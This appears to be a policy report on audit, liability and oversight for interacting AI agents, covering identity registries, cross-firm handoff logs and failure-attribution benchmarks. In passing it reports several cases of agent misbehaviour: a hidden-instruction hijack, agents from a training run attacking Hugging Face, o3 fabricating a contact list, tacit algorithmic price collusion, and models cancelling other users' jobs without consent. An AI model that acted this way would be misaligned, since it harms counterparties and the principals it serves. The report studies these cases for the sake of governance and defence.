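# Audit, liability and oversight rules for interacting AI agents

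## What has to be governed when AI agents interact

An AI agent is a software system that uses an AI model to plan a task, acts through tools such as a web browser or a payment service, observes the result, and repeats until the task is finished. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and negotiate with suppliers. As more companies and consumers adopt them, agents with different owners interact by buying from one another, handing over parts of a job, or bidding against each other. A group of agents that affect one another is called a multi-agent ecosystem.

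An ecosystem of AI agents can do damage even when none of them is faulty. Interaction harm comes from how agents affect one another, so rules that address one system and one company at a time are poorly suited to it. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2026) warned in *New Memo* that current governance and risk-management frameworks are not equipped to handle this kind of harm.

Each agent has a developer, who builds the model or the agent, a deployer, who puts it to use, and a principal, the person or organisation it acts for. One company can fill all three roles, or they can be split among companies that have never dealt with each other. Attribution means establishing which agents and which people or firms caused an outcome, and it gets harder as the number of parties grows.

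Agents can affect one another through many channels. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Gradient Institute in Australia, lists direct software calls, messages in plain English and shared files. Some connections are deliberate. Agents from the company Pactum already negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set limits, though humans still negotiate for the suppliers. In other cases a platform connects the agents, often through an orchestrating agent, which splits a task and delegates the parts to other agents. Each point where one agent passes a task, data or authority to another is called a handoff. Agents can also meet without anyone planning it. For example, when a customer lets a personal AI assistant talk to a company's service agent, a system that the company tested with people is now dealing with another agent.

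### What audit, liability and oversight do

In an audit, someone other than the team that built or runs a system examines it against a stated standard. The audit produces evidence, ideally before anything goes wrong.

Liability rules determine who pays for a failure, so a firm that expects to pay has a reason to prevent it. The National Law Review argued in *Rogue AI Agents Probed* that one substantial judgment in an early case could change how the whole industry tests, insures, contracts for and deploys agents.

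Oversight operates while the agents run. Reid and colleagues take it to mean keeping agents' activity visible to the people responsible for them, in a form those people can interpret and act on. Public oversight also involves regulators, who may be able to demand records or order a firm to stop.

Audit and liability rules depend on each other. A court can hardly divide a loss among firms that kept no usable records, and a firm that will never have to pay for a failure has little reason to fix the problems an auditor finds.

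### How a group of sound agents fails

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures among groups of AI agents by the agents' objectives and by whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to achieve it together. In one experiment, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to make way for emergency vehicles by pulling right, which they took as the US convention, and another to pull left, which they took as the Indian one. The trained pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for untrained copies. This shows that agents can block an emergency vehicle even when each correctly follows the convention it was taught. The experiment doesn't measure how often agents will clash in practice, because the models are old and the researchers deliberately gave them conflicting conventions.

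In this scheme, conflict covers any case where agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for one of them without making the others worse off. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. This works perfectly for that user, but if every diner had such an assistant, restaurants would appear full while being half empty. Making each agent more faithful to its principal would not help, because the problem comes from the principals' differing interests.

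Agents collude when they cooperate where the public wants them to compete. The best-known evidence comes from German petrol stations, many of which adopted pricing software from 2017. A review of the research, *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), reports that where two stations competed locally, prices rose by about 28 per cent if both adopted the software and did not change if only one did. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes the 28 per cent as a rise in margins, which means a much smaller rise at the pump, and adds that local monopolists' prices did not change. The original researchers had to use changes in pricing patterns to infer which stations had adopted the software, and the effect was significant in only one of their statistical approaches. The software was also much simpler than today's agents. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the programs had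 learned, without being told to, not to undercut each other.

The petrol case also shows why testing agents one at a time misses these failures. A test has to pair the agent with a person, a fixed script, or a rival that behaves as the tester assumes. The pricing software looks harmless when tested against a station that sets prices by hand. The harm appears only when both stations use such software, and neither station controls that combination. Similarly, each of the two driving models would pass a test on its own country's rules, and the failure appears only when they interact. The Gradient Institute draws the general lesson that safe and reliable agents do not necessarily make a safe and reliable system.

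Better models may largely solve miscoordination, which Hammond and colleagues expect to ease as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, where the agents' goals themselves conflict with the outcome people want, so more capable agents may do more harm. Waiting for the technology to mature is therefore a reasonable plan only for miscoordination.

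Another danger is correlated failure, in which one fault can appear at once in many agents that rely on the same model, tool or supplier. It can affect agents that never exchange a message.

### How far one firm can reach

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum set of rules that binds any two agents in an interaction. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which commissioned the work, was worried about risks that "no single organisation can fully see, control or manage on its own".

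In the first tier, one organisation owns every agent. It sets their goals and permissions, can read all their records, and can switch the whole system off. A travel-booking agent may still book a flight from the wrong city if another of the organisation's agents sends it a vague request. But the organisation can fix such problems without outside help, for instance by making its agents exchange forms with required fields. The Gradient Institute's earlier study, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), covered only this tier.

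In the second tier, the agents have several owners and an agreed set of rules, which the participants negotiate or a platform imposes. One example is a marketplace with terms of use. Each firm still controls its own agent, but it cannot inspect the others' agents, and its logs cover only its own systems. It also cannot undo a commitment alone once another firm has acted on it. A firm can recover these abilities only through the agreed rules, such as shared definitions, a duty to exchange records, and a cooling-off period before deals become final.

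In the third tier, the open environment, agents meet on public infrastructure with no common authority. A firm may not know who owns the agent it is dealing with, or whether it is dealing with an agent at all. It can still limit its own agent's tools and spending and treat every other party as untrusted. Anything beyond that depends on standards that others adopt voluntarily.

A firm chooses its tier when it decides where to deploy an agent, but it can later drift into another tier without noticing. A service agent leaves the first tier when customers' AI assistants start contacting it, even if its owner's risk register still lists it there. An attacker can also force an agent into another tier. The security company Zenity Labs used hidden instructions to make an agent open a new chat connection and receive messages through it from the attacker's bot.

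The tiers describe how much common governance exists. Someone judging a proposed rule also needs to know whether that governance works, which depends mostly on who can see the whole interaction, who must act on what they see, and who bears the loss if nobody acts. Governance is coordinated when firms and regulators share records, standards and duties so that it is clear who sees the whole interaction and who must act, and when the loss from inaction falls on someone who could have prevented the harm. It is fragmented when each party covers its own part and no one is responsible for the interaction as a whole.

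| | One owner | Shared rules | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the whole interaction? | The owner | The platform or a joint body, if the rules make firms share records | Nobody, by default |
| Who must act? | The owner | Whoever the rules name | Nobody, by default |
| Who pays if nobody acts? | Usually the owner | Whoever the rules or a court pick | Often whoever suffers the harm |

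The middle column has the most conditions, and good rules can change the most there. A marketplace may see every message but have no duty to read them, while a regulator may have that duty but no access. Either arrangement fails the test, even if it has many rules. International aviation passes much of the test. A flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, and it is routine because both countries work within a shared framework.

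### A loss that three firms cause together

In a hypothetical case, a company that stores temperature-sensitive medicines for several drug makers has a cooling unit that starts to falter on a Wednesday. The company's purchasing agent goes to an online marketplace for a replacement part and sets a deadline of 6 p.m. on Friday, meaning that the part must arrive by then. The marketplace's orchestrating agent splits the job into finding a seller, arranging transport and taking payment, and it passes the order to a supplier's sales agent. But the marketplace's message format defines "deadline" as the time by which goods must leave the seller.

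The supplier's agent ships the part at 5 p.m. on Friday and reports that it met the deadline. The orchestrating agent relays the report. The purchasing agent, which was told to avoid needless spending, cancels the rental unit it had reserved as a fallback. On Saturday the old unit fails. The part arrives on Monday, after medicines worth $10 million have spoiled.

Each agent did what its own firm had specified, and each would pass a test of its own task. The agents even used a structured form, the standard remedy for vague messages. But as Reid and colleagues warn, a field labelled "deadline" can mean different things on the two sides of a handoff.

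Nobody could see the whole interaction. The marketplace had the order and the shipping report, but only the storage company's records showed that the rental had been cancelled. Nobody had a duty to compare the two sets of records. The loss fell first on the drug makers, who owned the medicines but had no agent in the transaction. This is fragmented governance by the test above, even though all three firms had accepted the marketplace's terms of use.

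### Why firms underinvest in shared safeguards

Requiring the three agents to restate the terms in common definitions before any of them committed might have prevented the loss. Suppose this check costs $400,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 million loss from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. The expected loss then falls from $1 million to $200,000 a year, a reduction of twice what the check costs.

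A firm that expects to bear a third of any loss would save about $267,000 a year from the check, so it will not pay $400,000 for it alone. A firm that expects the drug makers to bear the loss would save nothing. If the three firms expect to share losses equally, they would all come out ahead by splitting the bill at about $133,000 each, but each would do better still if the other two paid. This is a collective action problem, in which each firm acts sensibly in its own interest and the group goes without a worthwhile safeguard.

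Some shared safeguards don't invite free riding in this way. A common log or a scheme for identifying agents does little for the first firm to join, because its value depends on others joining too. Firms fear going first and alone, but a trusted convenor with a firm start date may be enough to overcome that. Overcoming free riding usually takes compulsion or payment. Collusion is even harder to prevent, because the firms involved profit from it while consumers pay. Reid and colleagues conclude that controls against it have to be mandatory for everyone in the market.

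Researchers at a 2024 retreat expected competition to reward firms that reduce human oversight of their agents, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's summary, *Cooperative AI and Governance*. Similarly, an organisation whose agents limit their use of a shared resource loses out to those whose agents do not, as happens with fisheries and pastures. Reid and colleagues also point to Elinor Ostrom's work on such commons, which found that communities can sustain them through monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that rise with repeated offences. No firm can provide these safeguards alone. Regulators cannot provide them all either, according to the retreat's participants, who thought private companies would have to build much of the infrastructure.

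### Whether such rules are premature

Even so, one could argue that it is too early to legislate, because rules written while the practice is this new could fix the wrong design in law. When Reid and colleagues consulted industry in mid-2026, they found that organisations rarely connected agents to one another on purpose. Most agents either helped staff internally, where a person could check the output, or did narrow customer-facing jobs under strict limits. Where several agents did work in sequence, often only one was active at a time. The consultations were few, but other evidence points the same way. Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) concludes that it is not yet practical for agents to complete deals by themselves, in part because people do not trust them with money. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) cites a forecast that agents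 will complete $1.44 billion of US online retail sales from start to finish in 2026, a very small part of the market. It also cites a survey in which 67 per cent of consumers were unlikely to let an agent buy without a review.

Deliberate connections between agents are the wrong thing to count, because agents also come into contact unplanned. In PYMNTS's merchant survey, *The Agent Advantage*, 90 per cent of merchants had seen at least one sign of AI shopping in the previous year, and 12 per cent could not tell agents from human visitors. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the signs concern shoppers who used an AI assistant for research, not two agents striking a deal. But it does suggest that many firms would not know if their systems were dealing with agents. Retailers are already setting their own, different terms. According to Digiday, Walmart lets customers cap an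 agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, while Amazon has blocked Meta's shopping agent from its site. Unplanned contact can also be hostile. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, describes how agents from an OpenAI training run targeted the AI repository Hugging Face in mid-2026.

The other reply, from Reid and colleagues, is that identity systems, circuit breakers and ecosystem-wide monitoring are cheaper to build while the open environment is still forming, and may be impossible to add once large numbers of agents depend on whatever developed in their place. They offer no figures for this, and early standards sometimes turn out badly. The argument seems strongest for infrastructure whose value depends on everyone using the same version, since each year of delay leaves more incompatible systems to replace.

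The objection applies strongly to detailed rules on how agents must bargain or delegate, because nobody yet knows which designs will last. It applies much less to requirements that firms give agents a traceable owner, keep records other firms can use, and report failures. Those requirements would be useful under almost any design, and without them regulators would struggle to tell when the rarer and more dangerous interactions had become common.

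## Identifying agents and keeping records across firms

Auditors, courts and accident investigators all depend on attribution. An auditor needs to know that the agent now trading on a marketplace is the one that passed the tests. A court needs to know whom to order to pay. An investigator needs to know whose agent to stop, and which other firms run agents that use the same model. Srinivasan argued in a 2026 post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal that without a record of what passed between agents at each handoff, an injured party has almost no way to show which agent caused the harm.

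Attribution requires both a log of what each agent did and a way to identify the person or firm behind it. Even a perfect log does not reveal who is behind an anonymous agent, and knowing an agent's owner does not show that the agent caused the loss. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were eventually traced to OpenAI. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) warn that the next case may be harder to trace, because a malicious deployer may cover its tracks or an agent with no human principal may run on poorly monitored machines.

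### An identity scheme, step by step

Hadfield and colleagues describe a design from an August 2026 workshop, where 25 people from AI companies, universities, industry, standards bodies and regulators discussed infrastructure for interacting agents.

The scheme starts with a third-party registry that records the link between an agent and its principal. The principal must be a legal person, meaning a human or an organisation that a court can hold responsible.

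The agent then receives a pairwise pseudonymous identifier. Like a car's number plate, it means little to a stranger, but the registry can trace it to the principal. In existing login systems, "pairwise" means that each website gets a different identifier for the same user, so that the sites' owners cannot combine their data to track that user. If agent identifiers worked this way, two firms with separate logs of one agent would need the registry's help to discover that it was the same agent, which would protect privacy but slow an investigation.

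The registry also holds an agent profile. Its standard fields would be the agent's principal, what the agent may do and who approved that, and a "bill of materials" listing the underlying models, the tests they have undergone and the agent's provider. Other fields, such as the agent's purpose, would depend on the industry. The bill of materials could help with correlated failure, since a search of the registry could find every agent that uses a faulty model.

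Anyone dealing with an agent decides how much to check, just as a bank asks for identification to open an account but a shop doesn't ask for it when a customer pays cash. A marketplace might ignore the identity of an agent that is only browsing, confirm that an identifier exists before accepting an order, and check the agent's spending authority before a large payment.

The last step is disclosure. A neutral third party can hold the sensitive data in escrow and, if the agent has caused harm, release all or part of it under due process of law.

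Hadfield and colleagues think industry could start on this with existing and proposed standards, without a new law or government body. But because checking is optional, a marketplace that loses sales by turning away unregistered agents has a reason not to check. Criminals won't register unless they have to, so the scheme would stop them only where enough counterparties refuse to deal with unregistered agents. The proposal does allow for stricter requirements before riskier steps such as opening a bank account, renting AI chips or synthesising biological materials. Even then, the registered principal could be a shell company with no money.

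### Copies, splits and mergers

A firm can copy an AI agent, split it into versions that develop differently, or merge it with another, so an agent may not keep one identity for life as a person does. Hadfield and colleagues say that an identity protocol must track the ancestry and permissions of agents that last anywhere from 20 milliseconds to 20 years. This requirement describes what the protocol must do but not how, and copying, splitting and merging each need their own rule.

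Copying an agent can multiply its authority. If an agent that may spend $10,000 passes that permission to nine copies, its principal is exposed to $100,000 of spending. A registry could give each copy its own identifier, link it to its parent, and set one limit for the parent and copies combined. When a firm splits an agent into versions, the parent's test results gradually stop describing its descendants, so each version's profile should mark those results as inherited until someone repeats the tests. When agents with different principals are merged, it is unclear who is responsible for the merged agent. The simplest rule would be to refuse registration until one legal person accepts responsibility.

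Registering every helper agent that exists for a fraction of a second may be impractical. A principal could instead register the parent agent and take responsibility for any agents it spawns. This works only if the parent's log lists those agents, and it doesn't address agents that copy themselves outside any registered system.

### What a handoff record must contain

Srinivasan wants regulators to require a record of every handoff, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. The record should probably also include the time, so that investigators can put events at different firms in order, and the agent's authority, so that they can tell an agent that exceeded its permissions from one whose principal permitted too much.

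Take the spoiled medicines again, where the supplier's agent read a delivery deadline as a shipping deadline. Suppose outside developers A and B built the purchasing and sales agents. The records might then look like this:

| Time | Agent | Developer | Instruction | Authority | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wed 10:00 | Purchasing agent | A | Replace the part, avoid needless spending | Buy parts up to $20,000, cancel rentals | Order to marketplace: "deadline Fri 18:00" |
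| Wed 10:01 | Orchestrating agent | Marketplace | Fill order: "deadline Fri 18:00" | Place orders under the terms of use | Order to supplier: "deadline Fri 18:00" |
| Fri 17:00 | Sales agent | B | Fill order: "deadline Fri 18:00" | Sell and ship from stock | Part shipped, report: "deadline met" |
| Fri 17:01 | Orchestrating agent | Marketplace | Pass reports to the buyer | Send messages under the terms of use | Report to buyer: "deadline met" |
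| Fri 17:02 | Purchasing agent | A | Replace the part, avoid needless spending | Buy parts up to $20,000, cancel rentals | Rental unit cancelled |

Together, these records show that the purchasing agent gave up its fallback two minutes after the part left the supplier. They do not show why, because nothing in the orders or reports indicates that "deadline" had two meanings. Each record should therefore also identify the message format and version it follows, so that an investigator can look up how that format defines "deadline".

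The five records are spread across three firms. To join them, every agent must pass on the same order number, and the firms' clocks must agree. After a $10 million loss, each firm would also have a motive to edit its own log. If the sender and the receiver both record a handoff and sign each other's copy, neither can later change its version without creating a mismatch.

### What current standards cover

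The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. According to Srinivasan, NIST has made agent identity and authentication a research priority, and its concept paper explains how existing identity standards could be adapted for agents. A concept paper is an early step, and in August Reid and colleagues still listed agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure that other controls depend on.

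Communication standards are more developed. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents from different companies exchange messages. Other products check an agent's credentials and manage its access. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that these tools can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. They are promoting their own registry design, but the distinction doesn't depend on it. For example, a court may find that an employee had no right to issue a password, even if the password was valid.

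The OpenTelemetry project publishes common conventions for recording agents' actions and tool calls, but a log can follow them and still omit what an investigator needs. For *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) generated 216 faulty runs in which one component chose a valid reference to the wrong record, and the mistake took effect only several steps later. They showed the logs to five leading language models. With full logs, the models found the originating step in 34 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on the model. With only the generic fields that map directly onto OpenTelemetry, the models still detected nearly every failure but found the originating step in at most 0.5 per cent of cases.

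The most important field recorded the content of the decision, in this case which reference the component had chosen. When Zhu and Pu removed only that field, every model's accuracy at finding the fault's origin fell to zero. The gap may be smaller in ordinary failures, because they designed the faults to make this information matter and because OpenTelemetry users can record more than the generic fields. But a rule that requires only "OpenTelemetry-compatible logs" could leave investigators knowing little more than that something failed.

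### Finding the responsible agent in a log

Even if firms keep full logs, someone must still find the cause of a failure in them, and several research teams have tested how well AI can do this. Shaokun Zhang and other researchers built the first dataset for this task, Who&When, in 2025. They collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, and experts marked the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the earliest step that, if corrected, would have led to success. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the best method identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in 14.2 per cent, while some methods did worse than chance.

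Failures were hard to attribute partly because the Who&When logs recorded what the agents wrote but not what they had been given to read. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that at least 21 per cent of the Who&When failures cannot be reliably attributed from outputs alone. They gathered 220 new failures with complete inputs, tool logs and system configurations. Their best method for reading these logs identified the responsible agent in 65.9 per cent of cases and the faulty step in 30.3 per cent. Without the inputs and configurations, those figures dropped to about 54 and 17 per cent. Re-running the system from suspect points raised step accuracy only to 33.3 per cent. All these tests gave the method the correct answer to the failed task. Without that answer, the best method's accuracy on the complete logs was 59.1 per cent for agents and 26.1 per cent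 for steps.

In a dispute between firms, a firm that has only the messages it received from the other firm's agent is in much the same position as a researcher with the reduced logs.

Results on longer runs are no better. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failures that averaged 156 steps, compared with 22 in Who&When. The paper's own method found the responsible role in 51.1 per cent of cases and the step in 24.1 per cent. Always blaming the role most often at fault in each group of tasks would already have found the right role in 40.3 per cent. With a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the method reached 64.5 per cent for roles and 30.0 per cent for steps on a sample of 200 runs, and newer models may well do better.

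Some published scores are far higher. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that its trained system found the faulty step 88.5 per cent of the time on *Who&When Pro*, a set of 12,326 failures that researchers made by replaying a successful run up to some point, then inserting an error. The same method scored 27.1 per cent on the natural failures that Chen and colleagues had collected.

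Inserted errors can be easy to spot for reasons unrelated to understanding the failure. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) gave a simple word-based classifier one step at a time, so that it could not compare steps within a run. It still found the inserted error in all 311 runs of one system. Language models trained on those runs scored almost 100 per cent, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning text after the error. A regulator or court should give little weight to an attribution tool's accuracy on inserted errors.

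Examining handoffs directly helps somewhat. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) uses a model to check, for selected handoffs, whether the receiving agent used the information it received faithfully, introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one. In one example, a program correctly works out which two presidential birthplaces are farthest apart, and the next agent misreads the result. Adding these checks raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on the four sets of failures used to test them.

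For now, these tools look more useful for shortlisting the steps that may have caused a failure than for deciding which one did. On 126 natural failures, the three steps that Duan and colleagues' system ranked highest included the right one 78 per cent of the time. The researchers in these experiments also had each system's whole log in one place, which made the task easier than it would usually be in a dispute between three firms.

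### What a complete log cannot settle

Experts disagree about what caused a failure even when they have the whole log. When two people annotated the same run for *LongRCA Bench*, they named the same role 66.1 per cent of the time and the same step 40.3 per cent of the time. In more than a third of the pairs, their answers were over 20 steps apart. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that experts differed over which steps caused the failure in up to about 60 per cent of cases. Often they had different ideas of what the agents should have done. For example, one expert might think the agents should have searched the web first, while another accepted a plan that began with writing code.

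In and colleagues conclude that AI is better at attribution than its low test scores suggest, because tests that accept only one answer reject reasonable alternatives. This finding is more useful to an engineer, who can fix several plausible causes, than to a court, which has to decide who pays.

Some of the disagreement is about responsibility rather than facts. Suppose one agent gives a faulty instruction, a second carries it out, and a third, assigned to check the work, misses the error. The annotation rules of Zhang, Feng and colleagues place the failure at the instruction, while those of Chen and colleagues place it at the missed check, because the system could still have recovered until then. Both readings fit the same log. If the agents belong to different firms, which reading applies has to be settled by contract, by statute or in court.

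The spoiled medicines don't fit either rule well. The marketplace could have prevented the loss by translating the deadline, the supplier by reporting an arrival time, and the purchasing agent by keeping the rental until the part came. Nobody had the job of checking, and no agent disobeyed its instructions. Searching for the one faulty step means assuming there is one, but interaction harm need not have one.

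Sometimes the evidence fits two causes equally well. Zhu and Pu built pairs of runs with different origins but identical visible logs, so the only correct answer was that the cause could not be determined from the log. Two of the five models named a single cause every time, even when the prompt told them to check whether the evidence was sufficient. Any rule that lets investigators rely on such models should require "cannot tell" as a possible answer and, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends, keep a person responsible for consequential findings.

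### Two precedents from finance

Stock markets have already had to join records across firms. An order can pass from one broker to another and then to any of several exchanges, and each firm used to log its part in its own way. After the 2010 Flash Crash, US regulators took months to reconstruct one afternoon's trading. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a central database that follows orders in US shares and options from creation to execution or cancellation.

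The SEC did not approve a detailed plan until 2016. The operators replaced their first contractor in 2019, and brokers began reporting in 2020. Full reporting of customer information did not begin until 2024, nearly twelve years after the original rule. The system eventually cost about $250 million a year to run, several times the estimate in the 2016 plan.

The firms also disputed how to split the cost. In 2023 the SEC approved a formula that charged a third each to the buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the exchange, and let exchanges pass their share on to brokers. A federal appeals court threw out the formula in July 2025, partly because the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass on their share.

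Privacy caused a separate dispute. The original design would have put ordinary investors' names, addresses, birth dates and social security numbers into one database. Critics said this would make it a valuable target for hackers, and plaintiffs in a 2024 lawsuit argued that collecting everyone's trades without suspicion of wrongdoing was an unconstitutional search. The SEC dropped social security numbers and full birth dates in 2020, and in 2025 it stopped requiring most individuals' names and addresses. At the start of 2026, the database was still collecting orders while the SEC reviewed its scope, cost and funding.

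The legal entity identifier is a much narrower scheme that gives each legal entity a 20-character code. The G20 governments backed this global system after Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, when banks and regulators struggled to work out who was exposed to which of its many subsidiaries. Competing issuers check applicants' details, and a non-profit foundation supervises the issuers. Anyone can search the resulting database for free. It contains names, addresses and parent companies, but no transactions.

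Adoption was slow until regulators made the code a condition of doing business. From 2018 the European Union required investment firms to obtain a client company's code before trading for it, and the number of codes worldwide roughly doubled during 2017 as companies prepared. Holders must renew their codes every year, and many let them lapse. An agent registry would have a worse version of this problem, since agents change far more often than companies do.

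### Where to keep the records, and who should have to keep them

A handoff log can reveal a company's suppliers, prices and negotiating limits, or a customer's illnesses and purchases. If rivals can read one another's records, they could also find it easier to collude, which the system is meant to expose. These objections are strongest against a central store, where a single breach or an expansion of the permitted uses affects everyone whose records it holds. The Consolidated Audit Trail suggests that such a store is also slow to build, even for a regulated industry with fairly standard transactions. Agents' handoffs are less standardized, since they are often in plain English and can involve any kind of business.

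Leaving the logs with each firm avoids much of this, but a firm can delete its records before any duty to preserve evidence begins, or stall when others ask for them. As a safeguard, firms could send a neutral body only a cryptographic fingerprint of each record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record. The body would learn nothing about the contents but could later show whether a log is the original. It could not recover a lost record, so firms would also need a minimum retention period.

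It is probably better to keep agents' identities in a shared registry and store records of their actions separately. The registry can stay small, as the legal entity identifier system has, and companies' agents could use their legal entity identifiers to name their principals. Collecting all records centrally makes sense mainly in markets where a regulator has to watch many firms' transactions together. In those markets, the law should settle who pays for the system before anyone starts building it.

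Voluntary adoption can get a registry started, particularly if a few large marketplaces agree on one format, but it is unlikely to reach the firms with the most to hide. Blycha and colleagues favour an independent registry backed by government and want organisations to admit only registered agents. Europe's experience with company codes suggests a narrower mandate that might achieve most of the same result. Banks, cloud providers and large marketplaces would have to refuse consequential transactions from agents without a valid identifier. Srinivasan's logging duty could apply to those transactions first. Regulators should specify what information a record must contain, including the content of the decision, and leave the file format to standards bodies, which can revise it more easily than a legislature can amend a statute.

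## Auditing interactions as well as single systems

Good records let investigators reconstruct a failure after it has happened. The point of an audit is to find the weakness first. When an agent deals with other firms' agents, testing it alone is not enough, as the spoiled medicines show:

| What the auditor examines | The question | Likely finding in the medicines case |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent | Does it do its own task within its permissions? | Nothing wrong |
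| Handoffs | Do sender and receiver read each field the same way? | "Deadline" has two meanings |
| Likely counterparties | How does the agent behave with the agents it will probably meet, including careless and hostile ones? | The purchasing agent gives up its fallback on a seller's word |
| Shared dependencies | Which models, tools and message formats do the agents have in common? | Every order on the marketplace carries the same ambiguous field |
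| Group outcomes | Did the whole arrangement work, whoever was at fault? | Parts often arrive late |

Agents hand work to each other through shared files as well as messages. Reid and colleagues describe an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 invented a 93-person contact list and asked another agent to look it up. That agent created an empty file with the list's name, and every agent that later found the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. An auditor who read only the agents' messages would have missed how the error spread.

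The people who supervise the agents need testing too. Reid and colleagues suggest slipping known errors into the requests sent to human reviewers for approval, and counting how many the reviewers catch at their normal workload.

### What happens when agents work in groups

Two recent experiments measured how much a group's behaviour can differ from a single agent's. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had agents write software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that could not message one another. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to weigh saving lives against saving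 money.

The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Anthropic models. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. An auditor therefore cannot predict a team's behaviour from tests of its members, or even from tests of the same team on a different task.

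Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, or to fix it when they noticed. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the single agent's advantage. On the news task, however, they consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model. The labels for these behaviours also came from an AI model that had access to each run's outcome, although it had to quote evidence for each label.

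Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers asked the reviewers to look for safety problems. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent that had the duty to check the whole system and the authority to change any part of it. An auditor should ask who has that duty and authority. An agent can have them within one firm. But no firm will let an outsider's agent rewrite its software, so the nearest equivalent between firms is probably a marketplace with the power to hold a transaction until someone has checked it.

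All the agents in that experiment had one owner and a common goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that serve different users, which is closer to the situation on a marketplace. They built 77 scenarios in which users compete for something scarce, and compared one agent serving everybody with a separate agent for each user. Separate agents did worse in all four settings, even when they could message each other. The results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings were:

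| Setting | Measure | One agent for all | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | Share of the best achievable value | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for a software release | Share of the best achievable value | 92% | 81% |
| Full clinic, with patients' details spread over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |

In the fourth setting, group orders and bookings, a single agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as separate agents did.

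Rival firms will not share their budgets and bargaining limits with one common agent, so part of this gap comes from their need to stay separate. But clear procedures can close much of it. In the clinic, telling each agent to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from relatives raised Opus 5's overall success from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent for the single agent.

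As the number of agents sharing the computing budget grew from 4 to 16, the proportion that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent with Claude Sonnet 5, and from 82 to 25 per cent with GPT-5.6-sol. A test with only four agents would have missed most of this decline. OpenAI's and Alibaba's models also cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. The group usually scored higher in runs with such interference. An auditor who looked only at the group's total would therefore reward agents for overriding other people's instructions, so the audit also has to check how each principal fared.

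In the group orders, someone had sent the special request to the agent placing the order in at least 94 per cent of runs, but that agent had the request in view when it paid in only 47 to 67 per cent of runs. A log of handoffs would show the request as delivered even when the agent did not have it in view. Blocking payment until the agent had read its messages fixed 73 per cent of the failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46 per cent for trying again. Letting only a lead agent pay made almost no difference here, although a lead agent had helped a great deal with the computing budget, so remedies need to be tested again in each new setting.

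### Who can run which test

The easiest method is for a firm to simulate the agents it expects to meet. The firm needs nobody's permission and can deliberately corrupt a message, delay a reply or remove an agent to see whether the damage spreads. Reid and colleagues suggest testing against a range of plausible counterparties, which might include copies of the firm's own agent. The weakness is that the firm builds its own assumptions into both sides of the test. The medicine storage company would probably have built a simulated supplier that interpreted "deadline" as the company did.

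In a joint test environment, each firm brings its real agent to a sandbox that resembles the live market. Such a test would expose the two meanings of "deadline" if it ran until the part arrived. Reid and colleagues list mandatory participation as one of the terms a marketplace could impose. Firms may resist because an agent that bargains in a test may reveal its limits to rivals. They also have an incentive to enter an unusually well-behaved version. The host therefore has to keep bargaining data confidential and confirm that the version tested is the version deployed.

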